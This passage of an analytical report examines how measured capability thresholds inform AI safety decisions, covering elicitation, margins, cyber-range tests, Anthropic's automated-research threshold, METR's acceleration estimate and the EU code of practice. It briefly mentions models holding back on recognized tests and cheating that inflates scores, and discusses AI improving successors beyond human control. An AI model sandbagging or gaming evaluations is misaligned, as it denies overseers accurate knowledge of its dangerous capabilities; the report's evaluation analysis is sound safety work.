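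The evidence on pace is mixed. The best average score rose from 65% to 82% in the month or so between Epoch AI's two rounds, though the scores are comparable only if the tasks and grading stayed the same. OpenAI's new model, however, scored no higher than its old one. If OpenAI's internal horizon kept growing as slowly as Naam found, the delay would grow with every new model, and a benchmark threshold would become a worse guide each time to the work an agent can do alone.

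## Using measured thresholds in safety decisions

Safety thresholds usually concern activities too dangerous to let an agent attempt for real, such as shutting down a power company's network, so testers give the agent safer tasks instead. If it fails tasks that are clearly easier than the dangerous activity, they can infer that it would fail at the activity too, which is called a rule-out. If it passes tasks nearly as hard as the activity, this is a warning that the agent or its successor may be capable of it.

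### What a rule-out and a warning depend on

A rule-out is valid only if the agent performed at its best. A language model might hold back because it recognizes a test, or the testers might fail to get its best work. Efforts to prevent the second problem are called elicitation, and they include better prompts and tools, larger budgets, repeated attempts and sometimes extra training. The 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores under two scaffolds shows how much elicitation can matter. In the public log of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the resulting risk was low.

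The tasks also have to be representative. To rule out a dangerous capability, they have to be tasks that any agent with that capability could pass. An agent that fails to exploit memory bugs might still break into a system by tricking an employee. To support a warning, the tasks have to include the hardest parts of the dangerous activity. A model can do well on virology questions and still be little help to someone whose cell cultures keep dying.

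Poor elicitation makes an agent look weaker than it is, which undermines a conclusion that the agent lacks a dangerous capability. Memorized answers and cheating make an agent look stronger than it is, which undermines a warning that it has the capability. Neither problem undermines the opposite conclusion, so the most convincing evidence is a failure by an agent that had every advantage, or a success by an agent that had few advantages and did not cheat or rely on memorized answers.

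### How wide the margin has to be

An agent whose 50% threshold is just below the difficulty of the dangerous activity would still succeed at it fairly often, so such a threshold does little to rule out the danger. The table shows how far the activity must lie above the agent's threshold to keep the chance of any success below 5%. The middle column assumes a slope of 1 on an IRT scale, and the last column assumes a slope of 0.8 on METR's scale of human time.

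| Independent attempts | Gap in difficulty | Human time, as a multiple of the agent's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 40 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 730 |
| 100 | 7.6 | 13,000 |

For an agent with a 40-hour horizon and a single attempt, the dangerous project would have to take a skilled person about 1,600 hours. The larger multiples shouldn't be taken literally, because they extend the success curve far beyond any data. Repeated attempts at a task also tend to end the same way, so a hundred attempts help an attacker less than the table implies.

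The margin also has to last until the next test. If horizons double every 110 days, covering six months requires another factor of about three. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer covering a sixfold increase in scale, but the company later acknowledged that its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish that buffer. It could not confidently predict how much more capable a larger model would be, so it relied on observation and rough forecasts.

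### How examinations set a pass mark

Exam boards also have to turn a position on a difficulty scale into a yes-or-no decision. In the Angoff method, which dates from 1971, each expert on a panel estimates the chance that a barely competent candidate would answer each question correctly. The pass mark is the sum of these chances, averaged over the panel. If the average estimates for four questions are 90%, 70%, 40% and 10%, the pass mark is 2.1 out of 4.

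The bookmark method uses item response theory directly. Experts receive the questions in order of fitted difficulty and place a bookmark where the borderline candidate's chance of success drops below a chosen level, usually two-thirds. The pass mark is the ability that gives a two-thirds chance on the bookmarked question. With a slope of 1, this ability is 0.69 units above the question's difficulty. Choosing 80% instead would raise the pass mark by another 0.69 units, or a factor of about 2.4 in human time at a slope of 0.8.

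For AI, the panel would imagine the weakest agent that could give a particular kind of attacker serious help, then estimate its chance of completing each task. This is hard because nobody has seen such an agent, whereas examiners have met many borderline candidates and can check a pass mark against the results of people who went on to practice. The panel could instead picture a human attacker of modest skill, but tasks that are hard for people and tasks that are hard for agents often differ.

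The closest attempt seems to be a 2025 pilot study by SaferAI, a non-profit. Experts estimated how much an AI model that can solve particular Cybench tasks would help an attacker with one step of a cyberattack. They answered with probabilities, which a risk model can combine with estimates of the damage. No major developer appears to have set a safety threshold by either exam method.

### The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests

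The UK government's AI Security Institute grades its cyber tasks as beginner, apprentice, practitioner or expert, based on the experience a person would need to complete them. Expert tasks typically require more than ten years of experience. In early 2024, the leading models completed about 10% of apprentice tasks. No model completed an expert task until 2025, but in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview completed 73% of expert tasks.

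Single tasks don't show whether an agent can carry out a whole attack, so the institute also builds ranges, which are simulated networks that the agent must take over one step at a time. One range, a simulated corporate network, has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, doing so in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average.

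Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The rate could also rise quickly. If all 32 steps were equally reliable and failures were independent, a 30% success rate would mean each step succeeds 96.3% of the time, and raising per-step reliability to 99% would bring the success rate to 72%.

The range has no active defenders and does not penalize the agent for setting off alarms. This makes it useful for ruling out danger, since an agent that can't take over an undefended network is unlikely to take over a similar one with defenders. For the same reason, success on the range is only a warning about real networks. After Mythos Preview's results, the range could no longer be used to rule out this kind of attack by the model, but the results did not show whether it could beat a competent security team. Stronger models have come out since,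 and the institute does not publish a score at which a developer should withhold a model.

### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

One of Anthropic's safety thresholds concerns the speed of AI progress rather than a task. The danger is that AI systems will improve their successors faster than people can understand or control them. The current wording is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that a developer can meet the threshold either by having a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by observing or expecting two years' worth of normal progress in one year.

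The second route applies only if automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend, if it continues, seems likely to lead to further acceleration. "Normal" means both the pace Anthropic would expect without much AI help and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without that help.

Doubling the pace of AI progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity, because progress also depends on computing power, which researchers need to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the difference with a simple model. It assumes that better algorithms and more computing power each supplied half of the earlier growth. If only algorithmic progress speeds up, it has to triple to double the total. If algorithmic progress depends equally on labor and on computing power for experiments, it grows with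 the square root of labor, so tripling it takes nine times the labor.

| Speed-up of researchers' labor | Speed-up of algorithms | Speed-up of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

Cotra thinks the necessary speed-up is now about tenfold, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. The closeness of these figures gives the model some support, but both are uncertain, and a different split between algorithms and computing power would change every row of the table.

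### METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results of a review by METR staff, who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They divided the index's growth rate since October 2025 by its growth rate over the preceding 19 months.

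| Calculation | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The estimate depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) put it at about 1.7. Adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9. A tester with access only to public models could therefore have reached a lower, more reassuring estimate.

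The estimate also depends on the index having a meaningful unit. "Twice as fast" means twice as many index points a year, so Lewis's objection that capability has no natural scale fully applies. Stretching the upper part of the scale would increase the ratio without any change in the models. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so the newest models are the hardest to place on the index, and the ratio depends most on them.

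METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR also warned that the speed-up might be limited to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade.

A rival explanation doesn't require extra compute. In a comment posted after METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running forum thread, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's models had a similar break in 2024. Their pace of improvement roughly doubled when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and agents were then too weak to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's models show no break until late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the same boost from large-scale reasoning training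 later. If so, the pace of progress could have doubled without meeting the condition about automation.

This is the best argument against saying that Anthropic has met the threshold, and the public evidence isn't enough to refute it. METR itself thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the initial speed-up. Its argument that AI now sustains the pace relies on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

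### A threshold met on expectation

The redactions matter most when an estimate is close to the threshold. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private version's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned towards "not crossed".

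"Less than two" accurately summarized 1.97, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the estimate was to the threshold. Publishing the estimate with its interval would have given them much more information than reporting only which side of the threshold it fell on.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, states that Anthropic does not think the model has met the threshold, but is uncertain. A filing the next day for the company's stock-market listing states that Anthropic has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's whole research effort.

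Relying on expectations makes sense for this threshold because a benchmark trend speeds up only after the research behind the new models is done, and Anthropic has acknowledged that it noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards. But forecasts are harder to check than results, and METR was not free to publish the ones it saw. Outsiders know the decision, but not which future models it refers to or how much acceleration Anthropic expects.

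Once the threshold is met, the policy calls for measures such as recording all critical development work, using AI to search those records for security threats, and testing models more systematically for dangerous behavior. It does not require Anthropic to stop. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to following them alone.

### When tests run out

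Anthropic once used graded tasks to inform safety decisions. Its early policy set a benchmark of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, which are well within the reach of current agents. By February 2026, Anthropic still judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its research threshold, but described the necessary assessments as "more subjective than we would like". As models saturated its automated tests, it relied more on asking its own staff.

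Such surveys are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and criticized the staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the report's low risk estimate based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests.

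Small samples make it especially hard to rule out a capability. If 16 employees all say that a model can't replace a junior researcher, up to 17% of a much larger staff could still think that it can, at 95% confidence. People are also unreliable judges of their own speed. Developers in METR's trial believed that AI tools had sped them up, when the tools had actually slowed them down.

The wording of the question also matters. Heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 at Anthropic reported a median doubling of productivity, which corresponds to only a 1.2-fold speed-up of overall progress in the table based on Cotra's model. Anthropic reported a fourfold gain for Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one reading of that figure, in which Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if every technical employee could work four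 hours for each hour that passed. Redwood Research thinks a gain that large is very unlikely.

Counting output, such as lines of code, avoids the problem of self-assessment, but it doesn't measure how hard the work was or whether anyone needed it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, and says this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

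Biology has the same difficulty. In explaining version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing the tests doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Longer and harder graded tasks would help measure research and hacking ability, where a program can score the work, but scoring a laboratory experiment is harder to automate.

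### Capability tiers in the EU's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, brings measured thresholds closer to law. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives developers a recognized way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and addresses four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

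For each risk, a signatory must define tiers, normally in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above what the model has already reached. The signatory must also estimate when a model will reach a higher tier, and leave a safety margin for poor elicitation and errors in past assessments. It can use other criteria if it can justify why tiers don't suit a particular risk.

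A difficulty scale fits these rules well. A developer could define three cyber tiers as a 50% success rate on practitioner tasks, on expert tasks, and on full ranges with active defenders. A model that passes the first two but not the third would be measured at the second tier, with a defined tier still above it. Once a model passes everything in the suite, the developer cannot measure a higher tier until someone builds harder tasks. The code therefore gives developers a reason to build those tasks before they need them.

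However, the code lets each company define its own tiers. One company's second tier may be equivalent to another's third, and a developer that wants to avoid extra safeguards could set a tier's threshold just above what its model can do. The EU's AI Office can challenge that choice, but it will need its own evidence about which tasks correspond to real danger. Common tasks and a common pass mark would make companies' results comparable, but they would also give every company the same target to train for.

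### Whether to fix the number in advance

The main argument for a numerical threshold is that a company chooses it before knowing which result it will want. Once a model is finished, the pressure to release it is strong, and a vague standard is easy to reinterpret. Anthropic credits its early thresholds with forcing it to build better safeguards, including the filters against weapons-related requests that it activated in May 2025. A number also makes revisions visible. Anthropic clarified the definition of its research threshold in April 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a further update. Readers can compare the versions and judge whether the standard became looser as the models approached it.

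One argument against fixed thresholds is measurement error. Anthropic found its preset levels far more ambiguous than it had expected, because models approached them without clearly passing them. Arguing over whether 1.97 counts as two is a poor use of a safety team's time when the uncertainty is many times larger than the difference. A fixed threshold can also measure the wrong thing. The pace of progress might double because of a new training method, which wouldn't meet Anthropic's condition about automation but would leave people just as little time to respond. And if a benchmark score determines whether a product can be sold, its developer has a reason to keep the score within the permitted range.

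Much of the first problem comes from not stating the decision rule. METR's main estimate of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, would lead to opposite decisions under different rules. A company that acts only when the best estimate is above two would wait, as would one that requires the whole interval to be above two. A company that acts unless the whole interval is below two would already have acted.

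For catastrophic risks, the last rule is the right one, because unnecessary safeguards usually do less harm than missing ones. It also gives developers a reason to measure well, since they can avoid a false alarm by narrowing the interval. Under a rule that requires proof before safeguards apply, developers benefit from poor tests. A threshold should therefore come with its success rate, elicitation standard, margin and burden of proof, all written down before the results arrive.

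Lawmakers may soon need such details. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legal "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people. Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive, has suggested measurements that don't depend on a benchmark. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how developers divide up their computing power. These measurements would not saturate as a set of tasks does, but the companies hold the records, so a limit based on them would need inspectors with the access METR had and more freedom to publish.
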